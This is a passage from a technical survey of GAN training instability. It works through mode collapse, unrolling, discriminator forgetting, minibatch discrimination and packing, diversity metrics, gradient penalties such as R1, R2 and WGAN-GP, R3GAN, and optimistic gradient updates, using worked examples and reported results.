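The generator's loss is an average over the images it produces, so the generator minimizes it by always producing the single image with the highest score $D(x)$. This also minimizes the stronger generator loss, because $\log D(x)$ is highest at the same image. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) conclude that every generator update in ordinary training is a partial collapse towards one point.

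An example with two modes shows what happens next. Suppose the data consist of two points, A and B, each with probability ½. The generator produces A with probability $q$ and B with probability $1-q$, and the discriminator gives A the score $a$ and B the score $b$. The value of the game is

$$V = \tfrac12 \log a + \tfrac12 \log b + q \log(1-a) + (1-q)\log(1-b)$$

Suppose the discriminator currently gives A a score of 0.6 and B a score of 0.4. The table compares three generators, first against these fixed scores and then against the discriminator's best response to each generator.

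| Generator's output | $V$ with the scores fixed | $V$ after the discriminator's best response |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | −1.63 | −0.95 |
| Half A, half B | −1.43 | −1.39 |
| Only B | −1.22 | −0.95 |

With the discriminator's scores fixed, making only A is the generator's best choice. Once the discriminator has responded, making only A is one of the two worst choices. The discriminator's best response is to give A a score of ⅓ and B a score of 1. The generator then does best by making only B, and the discriminator responds by giving B a score of ⅓ and A a score of 1. The generator returns to A, and the cycle repeats. Metz and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where alternating gradient steps with a fixed learning rate also fail to converge.

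Which generators are solutions depends on the order of minimisation and maximisation. In $\min_G \max_D V$, the generator chooses first and the discriminator responds, as in the right-hand column, and the even split is the only solution. In $\max_D \min_G V$, the discriminator chooses first and the generator responds. The discriminator then does best to score both points ½, because the generator would otherwise put all its output on the higher-scoring point. The value is −1.39 in both orders. But when both points score ½, all three generators in the table get −1.39, so one that makes only A is as good a solution as the even split.

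Simultaneous gradient steps favour neither order. Goodfellow writes in the tutorial that researchers use them hoping for min-max behaviour but often get max-min behaviour. He also rejects a common explanation that the Jensen–Shannon divergence causes mode collapse. GANs that minimise an approximation of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the generator have the same problem, although that divergence is infinite if the generator misses a mode completely. Generators also often cover fewer modes than the Jensen–Shannon divergence would favour. Both observations suggest that mode collapse comes from the training procedure and not from the choice of loss.

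Best replies exaggerate the problem, however, because real training takes small steps. If the players in the two-mode game adjust $q$, $a$ and $b$ by simultaneous gradient steps, the Jacobian at the even split has eigenvalues $-4$ and $-2 \pm 2i$, so players who start nearby settle there as long as the step size is below ½. They settle because of the friction that Nagarajan and Kolter identified, which exists here because the generator always produces the same two points that the data contain. A generator whose output occupies a small region away from most of the data has much less friction.

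### Letting the generator anticipate the discriminator

Metz and colleagues changed the generator's objective so that it takes the discriminator's response into account. Before each generator update, their method simulates $K$ further training steps of the discriminator and evaluates the generator against the result:

$$f_K(\theta_G, \theta_D) = f\big(\theta_G,\; \theta_D^K(\theta_G, \theta_D)\big)$$

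$\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ are the parameters of the two networks, $f$ is the ordinary GAN value and $\theta_D^K$ is the discriminator after the simulated steps. With $K = 0$ this is ordinary training. As $K$ grows, the objective approaches the value after the discriminator's full response, so in the two-mode example the generator moves from the middle column of the table towards the right-hand one. Metz and colleagues call the method unrolling. The simulated steps affect only the generator's update, and the discriminator then takes one ordinary step.

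The gradient of $f_K$ has two parts. One is the usual gradient, which treats the discriminator as fixed. The other accounts for how the simulated discriminator would change if the generator changed, and it discourages the generator from concentrating on one point because the discriminator would soon give that point a low score. Giving the discriminator more training steps does not add this second part.

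Metz and colleagues used a mixture of eight two-dimensional bell curves arranged in a ring for their main demonstration. The ring had a radius of 2 and each curve had a standard deviation of 0.02, so neighbouring modes were about 77 standard deviations apart. The generator had two hidden layers of 128 units and the discriminator had one layer. The ordinary GAN put significant probability on only one mode at a time, moving around the ring without ever converging. With ten unrolling steps, the generator quickly spread its output over all eight modes and converged to the data distribution.

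Another test on the ring checked whether the second part of the gradient was responsible. When the networks alternated single steps, three unrolling steps were enough with or without the second part, probably because the discriminator in this small problem was already close to its best response. When the generator took five steps for each discriminator step, training needed five unrolling steps with the second part and ten without it. Some of the benefit of unrolling therefore comes from a better-trained discriminator, and anticipating the discriminator's response matters most when it lags behind.

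The main drawback of unrolling is the extra computation, which grows linearly with the number of steps. The gains were also less regular on a harder dataset, stacked MNIST. Each image combines three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, so there are 1,000 possible combinations, or modes. With a small discriminator, the ordinary GAN covered about 31 modes on average, and ten unrolling steps raised this to 327. With a discriminator twice that size, the ordinary GAN averaged 628 modes and ten steps raised this to 817, but a single step lowered it to 524. On a dataset of coloured digits, a single step also made the generated colours match the data less well, which Metz and colleagues suspect was due to added oscillation. They had to use small networks in the stacked MNIST test because reasonably sized GANs covered all 1,000 modes without unrolling.

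### Discriminator forgetting

As the generator moves around the ring, it eventually returns to modes that the discriminator had already learned to reject. In *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) observed this in their own ring experiment, where the generator moved clockwise until it returned to its starting mode. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while training on a new task. The discriminator trains only on real data and samples from the current generator, so nothing in its loss keeps its scores low for samples from earlier generators.

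Thanh-Tung and Tran tested this on a ring of eight bell curves. At iteration 3,500, the discriminator classified as real the points that the generator had been producing at iteration 3,000. The gradients at almost all the generated points also had similar directions, so the points moved together instead of spreading out. On MNIST, Thanh-Tung and Tran kept a set of old generated images and tracked the discriminator's scores for them from iteration 10,000 to 200,000. In an ordinary GAN, the scores varied randomly. With a gradient penalty, the discriminator consistently scored the images below 0.5, which marks them as generated.

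Thanh-Tung and Tran then showed the effect in the Dirac-GAN, where the real data are at 0, after replacing the straight-line discriminator with a small network that can form a peak. They proved that when the current generated point is at 1, the best such discriminator with bounded weights slopes downward all the way from left to right. It therefore scores points to the left of 0 at least as high as the real data, including places where the generator has been before. In simulations, the generator and discriminator oscillated around the equilibrium. When Thanh-Tung and Tran added one old generated point from the other side of 0 to the discriminator's training data, the discriminator formed a peak at 0 and the generator settled close to it, with small fluctuations that they attributed to the large learning rate.

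The proof concerns the best possible discriminator for the current data, so even a perfectly trained discriminator, whether or not it is a neural network, may fail to reject old samples that are no longer in its training data. Collapse can also occur without forgetting. Thanh-Tung and Tran found mild collapse in a GAN with a weaker gradient penalty, although its discriminator still gave its highest scores to the real images. These peaks in the score were too narrow to draw in generated images from farther away. Forgetting was less severe in convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, when trained on celebrity faces, but training still failed to converge on the more varied CIFAR-10 photographs.

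The most direct remedy is to replay old samples. Suppose the generator in the two-mode example used to make only A and now makes only B. If half of the generated samples shown to the discriminator are old and half are current, A and B appear equally often. The discriminator's best response is then ½ at both points, so the generator gains nothing by jumping back to A. Liang and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Shrivastava and colleagues that replaces half of each discriminator batch with old generated samples. The reasoning is that a generated sample should count as generated no matter when the generator made it.

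Replay requires the training program to store old samples, and half of each batch no longer provides information about the current generator. Thanh-Tung and Tran add that the number of samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension, so a stored set covers only a small part of what an image generator has produced. They still credit a buffer of recent samples with reducing oscillation in the earlier work.

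Storing old discriminators instead of old samples worked badly in Metz and colleagues' ring experiments. They trained the generator against five discriminators from different points in training. Longer gaps between them made training less stable, and in some runs the generated points left the plotted area. Their explanation is that a discriminator gives reliable scores only near the data it trained on. Once a discriminator is frozen, the generator can move to places where the scores are wrong, and nothing corrects them. Replay avoids this because a single discriminator keeps training on both old and new samples.

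Liang and colleagues proposed an alternative that stores no samples. It adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i S_i (\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2$$

where $\bar\theta_i$ is a weighted average of past values of weight $i$ and $S_i$ estimates how important that weight was for recognising earlier generated samples. Important weights then change slowly while the others adapt. Older estimates count for less, since otherwise the penalty would tie the discriminator to its poor early state. Liang and colleagues report better images on CelebA and CIFAR-10 and better generated text on a set of image captions.

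### Scoring several samples together

Replay gives the discriminator information about the past, but each score still depends on one sample, which limits how well the discriminator can detect repetition. A batch of 64 copies of one realistic image gets the same average score as 64 different, equally realistic images. The discriminator can penalize repetition only by training on batches in which an image is too common and then lowering its score for that image. A frozen judge that scores one attack at a time cannot adjust its scores this way, so an attack gets the same score no matter how often it is repeated.

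Repetition also removes the information the generator would need to recover. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) explain in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* that identical outputs receive identical gradients, so training cannot separate them.

Scores that depend on pairs change this. Suppose a scorer gives 0.6 to a pair of different samples and 0.4 to a pair of identical ones. If the generator makes A with probability $q$, two independent samples differ with probability $2q(1-q)$, so the average score is

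$$0.4 + 0.2 \times 2q(1-q)$$

This is 0.4 for a generator that makes only A or only B, and 0.5 for one that splits evenly between them. The generator therefore does best against this fixed scorer by producing both kinds.

Salimans and colleagues built such comparisons into the discriminator in a method called minibatch discrimination. A layer of the discriminator computes a set of features for each image in the batch. It then measures how similar each image is to every image in the batch, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds up the similarities:

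$$o(x_i)_b = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\|M_{i,b} - M_{j,b}\|_1\right)$$

$M_{i,b}$ is row $b$ of the learned features of image $i$, and $n$ is the number of images in the batch. In a batch of 64 identical images, every sum is 64. In a batch of very different images, each sum is close to 1, the image's similarity to itself. The discriminator still gives each image its own probability of being real, but it also uses these sums. The layer processes real and generated images in separate batches, so unusually high sums are evidence that a batch came from the generator.

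Lin and colleagues proposed a simpler approach, called packing. The discriminator receives $m$ samples joined together, all real or all generated, and returns one probability for the whole group. Only its input layer has to grow. In the two-mode example, pairs of real samples are AA, AB, BA and BB equally often, while a generator that makes only A produces only AA. Against the best discriminator, the collapsed generator's loss is higher than that of the even split by 0.43 when the discriminator scores single samples and by 0.76 when it scores pairs.

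Lin and colleagues compared packing with an ordinary GAN and with minibatch discrimination on a ring of eight bell curves, a grid of 25 bell curves, and stacked MNIST. The table gives the average number of modes covered over ten runs.

| Method | Ring (of 8) | Grid (of 25) | Stacked MNIST (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 6.3 | 17.3 | 78.9 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 4.3 | 23.8 | 24.5 |
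| Packing, 2 samples | 7.9 | 23.8 | 1,000 |
| Packing, 4 samples | 7.8 | 24.8 | 1,000 |

With the same networks, minibatch discrimination did well on the grid and badly on the ring, where it covered no modes in two of the ten runs. Packing was more consistent. Lin and colleagues varied the size of the discriminators on the grid to check that packing did not win just by adding parameters, and found little effect. Packing's advantage did depend on the set-up. With the small networks from Metz and colleagues' stacked MNIST test and the smaller discriminator, packing four samples covered 667 modes, against 327 for ten unrolling steps. With the larger discriminator, the two were almost equal, at 820 and 817.

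The ordinary GAN's result on the ring also shows how much collapse depends on the networks. Lin and colleagues used the same ring as Metz and colleagues, scaled to half the size, but with a deeper and wider generator and discriminator. Their ordinary GAN covered 6.3 modes on average, while Metz and colleagues' covered one at a time.

Later image GANs simplified minibatch discrimination by giving the discriminator only a measure of how much its features vary across the batch. Huang and colleagues note that this raised coverage of stacked MNIST only from 857 to 881 modes in one earlier model, whereas a model trained with their own loss, which scores each generated image relative to a real one, covered all 1,000.

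### How researchers measure variety

Researchers can count modes only if they know what the modes are. On the ring and the grid, a mode counts as covered if at least one generated point lies within three standard deviations of its centre. On stacked MNIST, a separately trained classifier identifies the three digits in each image. The classifier assigns digits even to an illegible image, so noise can increase the mode count.

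Mode counts also ignore how often each mode appears. Lin and colleagues generated 26,000 images per run on stacked MNIST. With that many images, a generator that puts 90 percent of its output on one mode and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 would produce about 2.6 images of each of those on average. Its expected count would still be about 926 modes out of 1,000. Researchers therefore also report the reverse KL divergence, which compares the frequencies of the modes in the generated and real data. It is zero for a perfect match and would be about 5.9 for this generator, near the maximum of 6.9 for a generator with one mode. The share of high-quality samples, those close to some mode, cannot replace either measure, because a generator can reach 100 percent by covering very few modes well.

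When photographs have no labelled modes, researchers often measure variety by recall, the share of real images that lie close to at least one generated image. They usually judge closeness by comparing features from a pretrained network, so the result depends on the network and on the cut-off for "close". Recall is also a poor measure of how often the generator produces each kind of image, because one rare generated image can be enough to cover a real one.

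The Inception score of Salimans and colleagues measures quality and variety together. A pretrained classifier labels each generated image, and the score is high if the individual labels are confident and the images are spread evenly over the classes. The score can't detect repetition within a class, so a generator that repeated one perfect picture of each class would get the maximum score.

Lin and colleagues tested generated celebrity faces for near-duplicates. They drew 1,024 images at a time, found the 20 closest pairs by pixel distance and asked three people whether any of them were duplicates. Between 42 and 100 percent of the ordinary GAN's batches contained duplicates, depending on the size of the discriminator. With packing in pairs, the range was 0 to 33 percent. If a generator made $N$ different images equally often, a batch of 1,024 would have an even chance of containing a duplicate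 at $N \approx 760{,}000$. A low duplicate rate therefore suggests that the generator makes many different images, but it does not establish that they cover the same range as the real ones.

Looking at samples is an unreliable test of variety. Metz and colleagues point out that a viewer cannot spot missing modes if there are more modes than pictures shown, and that dropping modes often improves the pictures because the generator can concentrate on the most typical ones. They trained GANs on CIFAR-10 with 0, 1, 5 and 10 unrolling steps and found no obvious difference in visual quality. They then searched for the random vector that brought each generator's output closest to a given training image. The GANs with ten unrolling steps gave the closest match for 61 percent of the images, compared with less than 1 percent for those without unrolling.

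## Gradient penalties and why some of them make training converge

A gradient penalty charges the discriminator for its slope, which gives the Dirac-GAN's discriminator the reason to become flat that it otherwise lacks. The slope there is $\psi$ everywhere, so Mescheder and colleagues use the penalty

$$R(\psi) = \frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. Only the discriminator pays this cost, and the generator's objective stays the same.

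### Adding friction to the Dirac-GAN

With the penalty, the two parameters move according to

$$\dot\theta = -\psi f'(\psi\theta), \qquad \dot\psi = \theta f'(\psi\theta) - \gamma\psi$$

Only the last term is new. The other terms still cancel in the rate of change of the squared distance from the equilibrium, so half the squared distance now changes at the rate $-\gamma\psi^2$. The distance falls whenever the discriminator is tilted. It stops falling when the discriminator is flat, but the discriminator immediately tilts again unless the generator is also at 0. With infinitely small steps, the pair therefore converges to the equilibrium from any starting point.

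The Jacobian at the equilibrium gives the speed:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -f'(0) \\ f'(0) & -\gamma \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 + \gamma\lambda + f'(0)^2 = 0$, so

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}$$

The penalty strength $\gamma$ appears in the same place as the friction $q$ in Nagarajan and Kolter's analysis, but the friction now comes from the penalty instead of the spread of the data. For any positive $\gamma$, both eigenvalues have negative real parts, so simultaneous and alternating steps both converge if they start close enough to the equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough.

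The square root is imaginary when $\gamma$ is below the critical value $2|f'(0)|$, and the players then spiral toward the equilibrium. At the critical value, they approach it without spiraling. The original GAN uses the logistic loss, for which $f'(0) = \tfrac12$ and the critical value is 1.

| $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Motion near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm 0.5i$ | Circles at a constant distance |
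| 0.2 | $-0.1 \pm 0.49i$ | Spirals inward, with about 1.8 turns for each tenfold cut in distance |
| 1 | $-0.5$, twice | Approaches without turning |
| 2 | $-0.13$ and $-1.87$ | Approaches without turning, but more slowly |

Too strong a penalty slows convergence. At $\gamma = 10$ the slower eigenvalue is about −0.025, which makes the final approach about twenty times slower than at $\gamma = 1$. This happens because the penalty keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator gets very little gradient.

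Training can be very fast at the critical value, $\gamma = 1$. Suppose the learning rate is 2, the generator starts at 0.1 and the discriminator starts flat, so $(\theta,\psi) = (0.1, 0)$. One simultaneous step moves the pair to $(0.1, 0.1)$, and a second moves it to about $(0.0005, -0.0005)$. Without the penalty, every simultaneous step would have moved the pair farther from the equilibrium at $(0, 0)$.

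### R1, R2 and the convergence theorem

In a real GAN the slope differs from one image to another, so a penalty has to specify where to measure it. Mescheder and colleagues define two versions:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right]$$

Here $D(x)$ is the raw score, and $\nabla_x D(x)$ gives how fast the score changes with each pixel of $x$. R1 measures the slope at real images, and R2 measures it at the generator's current images. In the Dirac-GAN, both reduce to $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$. R1 and R2 simplify a penalty that Roth and colleagues derived in 2017, which included extra weighting terms.

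Both penalties are zero-centred, meaning that they are zero only where the discriminator's slope is zero. They therefore don't move the ideal GAN solution, where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator is flat, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero there. Without the penalty, the discriminator could not improve its objective by changing, and the penalty can only lower that objective.

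The discriminator's slope matters for images because photographs probably occupy a thin region of the space of possible images. Training on real photographs determines the discriminator's scores within this region, but not how they change as an image moves out of it. Even if the generator is perfect, the GAN loss does not push the discriminator to remove a slope that points out of the region. R1 penalizes the slope at each real image in every direction, including the directions that lead out of the region.

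With one parameter per network, the friction becomes

$$q = -2f''(0)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial D}{\partial \psi}\right)^2\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 D}{\partial x\,\partial \psi}\right)^2\right]$$

with both averages over the real data. The first term is Nagarajan and Kolter's and depends on how much a change in the discriminator's weight alters its scores at the data. The second depends on how much it alters the slopes there. In the Dirac-GAN the first term is zero and the second is $\gamma$. The second term also helps when the first is small but not zero. For the narrow bell curve with standard deviation 0.1, simultaneous steps needed about 184,000 steps to cut the distance tenfold. With $\gamma = 0.2$ they need about 107.

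Mescheder and colleagues prove that this works for general GANs under three assumptions.

1. The generator can reproduce the data exactly, and at the equilibrium the discriminator's raw score is zero on the data and in a small neighbourhood around it.
2. The function $f$ satisfies $f'(0) \neq 0$ and $f''(0) < 0$, as the logistic loss does.
3. Near the equilibrium, the weights that give a perfect generator form a smooth surface, and so do the weights that give a flat discriminator. Moving the discriminator's weights off its surface changes its scores or slopes at the data to first order. Moving the generator's weights off its surface produces a change that the discriminator can detect, also to first order.

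The third assumption accounts for there being a whole family of equilibria, since many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Under the theorem's assumptions, simultaneous and alternating gradient steps with R1 or R2 converge to this family if they start close enough and the learning rate is small enough. The distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The theorem does not require Nagarajan and Kolter's assumption that the generator and the data occupy the same region. A separate proof covers $f(t) = t$, which Wasserstein GANs use.

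The theorem is local, so it doesn't guarantee that a run starting from random weights will converge. It also assumes that the generator can match the data exactly, which a network of limited size usually cannot do. Mescheder and colleagues left the case of an inexact match, and the effect of training on finite samples, to future work.

They trained GANs with six architectures on four two-dimensional datasets and estimated how far the generated points were from the real distribution. For every method they tried two optimisers with four learning rates each and reported the best setting. R1 and R2 performed about equally and slightly better than training without a penalty. The difference was larger on images. GANs trained without a penalty on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, or on celebrity faces at a resolution of 1024 × 1024 soon suffered mode collapse, whereas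 training with R1 was stable.

### Instance noise

An older remedy adds independent Gaussian noise to every real and generated sample before the discriminator sees it. The noise was meant to keep the divergence between the two distributions well defined even when they do not overlap. Mescheder and colleagues showed that it also damps oscillations in training.

Suppose the generator in the Dirac-GAN is already at 0 and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. Real and generated samples now both spread out around 0, so a tilted discriminator gives high scores to some real samples and low scores to some generated ones. Expanding the objective for small $\psi$ gives

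$$\mathbb{E}[f(\psi x)] + \mathbb{E}[f(-\psi x)] \approx 2f(0) + f''(0)\,\sigma^2\psi^2$$

For the logistic loss $f''(0) = -\tfrac14$, so tilting costs the discriminator $\tfrac14\sigma^2\psi^2$. This is the gradient penalty with $\gamma = \sigma^2/2$. The eigenvalues are

$$\lambda = f''(0)\sigma^2 \pm \sqrt{f''(0)^2\sigma^4 - f'(0)^2}$$

and turning stops at $\sigma^2 = |f'(0)|/|f''(0)| = 2$, a standard deviation of about 1.41. Roth and colleagues had arrived at their penalty from the other direction, as an approximation to the effect of instance noise. A penalty adds this friction without blurring the samples that the discriminator sees.

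### Why the Wasserstein penalties fail on this example

The Wasserstein GAN also restricts the discriminator's slope, but it only caps it, which is not generally enough for training to converge. If the cap is 1, the best discriminator has slope 1 when the generator is to the right of the data and −1 when it is to the left, so its slope must jump as the generator crosses 0. Gradient steps cannot follow this jump, because the discriminator's gradient is $\theta$, which is close to zero there. As long as the slope stays below the cap, the game is exactly $xy$, and simultaneous steps spiral outward. Mescheder and colleagues prove that neither simultaneous nor alternating steps generally converge for any fixed number of discriminator steps per round.

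WGAN-GP, a widely used version that Gulrajani and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the cap with a penalty:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\left[\left(\|\nabla_x D(\hat x)\| - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The points $\hat x$ lie at random positions on the lines between real and generated samples. This penalty is one-centred, so it is zero when the slope is 1 and $\gamma/2$ when the discriminator is flat. In the Dirac-GAN it becomes $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(|\psi|-1)^2$. Even when the generator is perfect, the penalty pushes a nearly flat discriminator towards a slope of 1 or −1, and this slope then moves the generator off the data.

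Close to the equilibrium, the discriminator's gradient has a size of about $\gamma$, however small $\theta$ and $\psi$ are. With learning rate $h$, each discriminator step is therefore about $h\gamma$ long, and training cannot converge because the steps do not shrink. Mescheder and colleagues add that keeping the discriminator exactly optimal, or using different learning rates for the two networks, might restore convergence for both kinds of Wasserstein GAN.

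WGAN-GP worked well enough in practice to become popular, and Mescheder and colleagues left the explanation to later research. Their two-dimensional experiments suggest a possible explanation. With R1 or R2, the discriminator ended up at zero in a neighbourhood of the data, as the theorem describes. With WGAN-GP or no penalty, training settled at a different kind of stable equilibrium, which they call an energy solution. The Dirac-GAN has no energy solution because its only equilibrium is at the origin, so a method that fails on the Dirac-GAN may still reach a stable equilibrium in a larger network.

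### The relativistic loss and R3GAN

Success on the Dirac-GAN does not guarantee success in larger networks either, as Huang and colleagues found when they built R3GAN, a simplified image GAN. They wanted a loss that would prevent both circling and mode collapse, so they combined gradient penalties with the relativistic paired loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed in 2018:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[f\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\right]$$

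The ordinary loss scores real and generated images separately. If a single threshold divides the two groups, the generator can reduce its loss by moving all its images just past it, wherever that is easiest. The relativistic loss instead compares each generated image with a real one. According to Huang and colleagues, this keeps a boundary close to every real image, so the generator cannot ignore part of the data. They cite a 2020 proof by Sun and colleagues that the ordinary loss has exponentially many bad local minima, which correspond to collapsed generators, while the relativistic loss has none.

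Even without bad minima, gradient steps may not find the good one. In the Dirac-GAN the real image is always 0 and gets the score 0, so the relativistic loss is $f(\psi\theta - 0) = f(\psi\theta)$. This differs from the ordinary Dirac-GAN loss only by the constant $f(0)$, so the gradient vector field is the same and the players follow the same circles. Huang and colleagues extended Mescheder and colleagues' theorem to the relativistic loss with R1 or R2. The main change is that the discriminator may give the data any constant score, because only differences between scores matter.

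Either penalty is enough for the theorem, but R1 alone failed in their first test, which used small networks trained on stacked MNIST, a dataset with 1,000 combinations of digits.

| Loss | R1 only | R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | Diverged | 693 modes, reverse KL 0.93 |
| Relativistic | Diverged | 1,000 modes, reverse KL 0.08 |

In the failed runs, the discriminator's slope at the generated images exploded, and values of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100 did not help. Huang and colleagues point to the theorem's assumption that training starts near the equilibrium. Early in training, generated images look nothing like real ones, and a powerful discriminator can be flat at the real images but extremely steep at the generated ones. R2 penalizes the slope at the generated images. In the table, R2 prevented divergence, while the relativistic loss improved variety.

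However, R1 alone was enough for Mescheder and colleagues' ImageNet model and for a version of StyleGAN2 (a leading image GAN from 2020) from which Huang and colleagues had removed almost all the special features.

Huang and colleagues used that stripped model to measure how the new loss affected image quality. They scored it by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a pretrained classifier's features for generated and real images. Lower scores are better. On photographs of faces, the full StyleGAN2 scored 7.52 and the stripped version 12.46. Adding the new loss to the stripped version improved its score only to 11.65. Most of the gain came from a more modern network architecture, which brought the score to 7.05. They argue that the stable loss made it possible to change the architecture. That is plausible, but the final scores still do not measure the benefit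 of the penalties alone.

After longer training, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on the faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, it scored 2.09 with one pass through the network, slightly better than EDM, a diffusion model that scored 2.23 with 79 passes. The final architecture also covered all 1,000 modes of stacked MNIST, with a reverse KL of 0.029. WGAN-GP covered 959 of them, even though it fails on the Dirac-GAN.

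Its recall, which measures variety, was 0.59 on ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64, compared with 0.48 for an earlier GAN and about 0.63 for many diffusion models. Stable training had therefore not entirely closed the gap in variety with diffusion models.

### Penalties in larger image models

Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on ImageNet at higher resolutions. Two later projects took its loss to 256 × 256 pixels and replaced its convolutional networks with transformers, the architecture behind language models. Both used a cheaper version of the penalties. An exact gradient penalty is itself a derivative, and training has to differentiate it again, which is expensive for large networks. The cheaper version adds a little Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image and compares the two scores:

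$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(D(x) - D(x+\epsilon)\right)^2$$

For small noise, the difference between the scores is about $\nabla_x D(x) \cdot \epsilon$, whose average square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2$, so the squared difference divided by $\sigma^2$ is about the squared slope on average.

Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, reached an FID of 2.18 with this method in 60 passes over the training data. Even with the penalties, they found that larger models diverged with the settings that worked for smaller ones until they reduced the learning rate in proportion to the width of the network.

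Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the limits of the penalties more clearly in *Adversarial Flow Models*. They trained a standard transformer with the relativistic loss and both penalties, and training diverged at all three penalty strengths they tried. They attribute this to the GAN objective, which determines which images the generator should produce but not which random vector should produce which image. The penalties do not change this. Infinitely many assignments are equally good, and the generator keeps drifting between them.

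They added a penalty to the generator's loss for the squared distance between its input and its output, which favours one particular assignment. With this penalty, training succeeded, and their best single-pass model of standard depth reached an FID of 2.38. Unlike R1 and R2, this penalty is not zero at the solution, because it always pushes the generator to copy its input. In a smaller model, keeping the penalty constant gave an FID of 29.4 after 100 passes over the data, while gradually reducing it to a twentieth of its initial strength gave 8.51. The KL penalties in attacker-defender training similarly pull a model towards a fixed reference that need not be the solution.

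Even a stable adversarial loss may not improve a model. The 2026 paper *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* applied R3GAN's loss and penalties to filling gaps in time series and reported a negative result.

### What the penalties require

R1, R2 and the one-centred penalty need inputs that can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and a discriminator whose score has a derivative with respect to those inputs. Pixels can change this way, as can the compressed image representations that Hyun and colleagues used. Instance noise and the penalties that take less compute do not calculate the derivative, but they still need a slightly altered sample to be a valid input. Sampled words do not meet these requirements because they cannot change by small amounts.

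Recent methods still use the derivative with respect to the input, but in different ways. *AgentGarten* (2026), a paper on simulated worlds for AI agents, reduces the computation needed for exact R1 and R2 penalties by freezing most of the discriminator and training only its final part. This still requires a backward pass through the frozen layers to the input. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026), by the same team as *Adversarial Flow Models*, uses no gradient penalty. Its generator predicts the direction in which a noisy image should move, and the discriminator's score is the derivative of its output with respect to the input along that direction.

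The penalties also work by changing the discriminator's weights, so they can help only while the discriminator is still learning. A frozen scorer with a steep slope would keep that slope however large the penalty was.

Consensus optimisation, which Mescheder and colleagues proposed in 2017, does not need continuous samples because it penalizes the gradients with respect to the networks' weights instead of the input. It adds $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|v\|^2$ to both players' losses, where $v$ is the gradient vector field. In the Dirac-GAN the eigenvalues become $-\gamma f'(0)^2 \pm i f'(0)$, so the players still circle the equilibrium but move inward. However, the players can also reduce the penalty by moving to any point where both gradients vanish, whether or not it is a solution. Mescheder and colleagues warn that in deep networks the method can create points of attraction that the original game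 did not have.

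## Optimistic updates, extra-gradient steps and averaging

Gradient penalties change the game between the two networks. Other methods keep the original game and either alter each network's update step or average its weights over successive steps.

### The optimistic update

In plain simultaneous steps, each player reacts to its opponent's current position, although the opponent is about to move. An optimistic update corrects for this by assuming that the gradient will change in the next step by as much as it changed in the last one. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the player who lowers the value, the update is

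$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\big(g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1})\big) = x_t - 2\eta g_t + \eta g_{t-1}$$

so the player moves along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. The other player does the same with the signs reversed. Popov devised the update long before GANs existed, and Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, applied it to GAN training. In the game $xy$ it becomes

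$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 2\eta y_t + \eta y_{t-1}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 2\eta x_t - \eta x_{t-1}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and a start at $(1,1)$, the first step is a plain one to $(0.9, 1.1)$ because there is no previous gradient yet. This raises the squared distance from the origin from 2 to 2.02. The second step leads to $(0.78, 1.18)$ and the third to about $(0.65, 1.25)$, with squared distances of 2.001 and 1.980. Plain steps would have given 2.040 and 2.061. After 100 steps, the distance is about 0.61 times its starting value, compared with 1.64 times for plain steps.

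The correction works because the change in the gradient points toward the origin. At $(x,y)$ the players move along $(-y,x)$, and one step later this direction has changed by about $\eta(-x,-y)$. Adding the change to the next step pulls the players inward by a fraction $\eta^2$ of their distance from the origin, or 1 percent when $\eta = 0.1$. A plain step moves them outward by half as much, so they end up 0.5 percent closer to the origin. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Training GANs with predictive projection centripetal acceleration*, follow earlier work in comparing the correction to the centripetal acceleration that keeps a moving object on a circle.

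The exact rate comes from the characteristic equation, which de Montbrun and Renault give for this game:

$$\lambda^2(1-\lambda)^2 + \eta^2(1-2\lambda)^2 = 0$$

Each solution $\lambda$ is a number by which one step can multiply the players' current and previous positions together. For step sizes up to ½, the solutions have the sizes

$$|\lambda| = \sqrt{\tfrac12\left(1 \pm \sqrt{1-4\eta^2}\right)}$$

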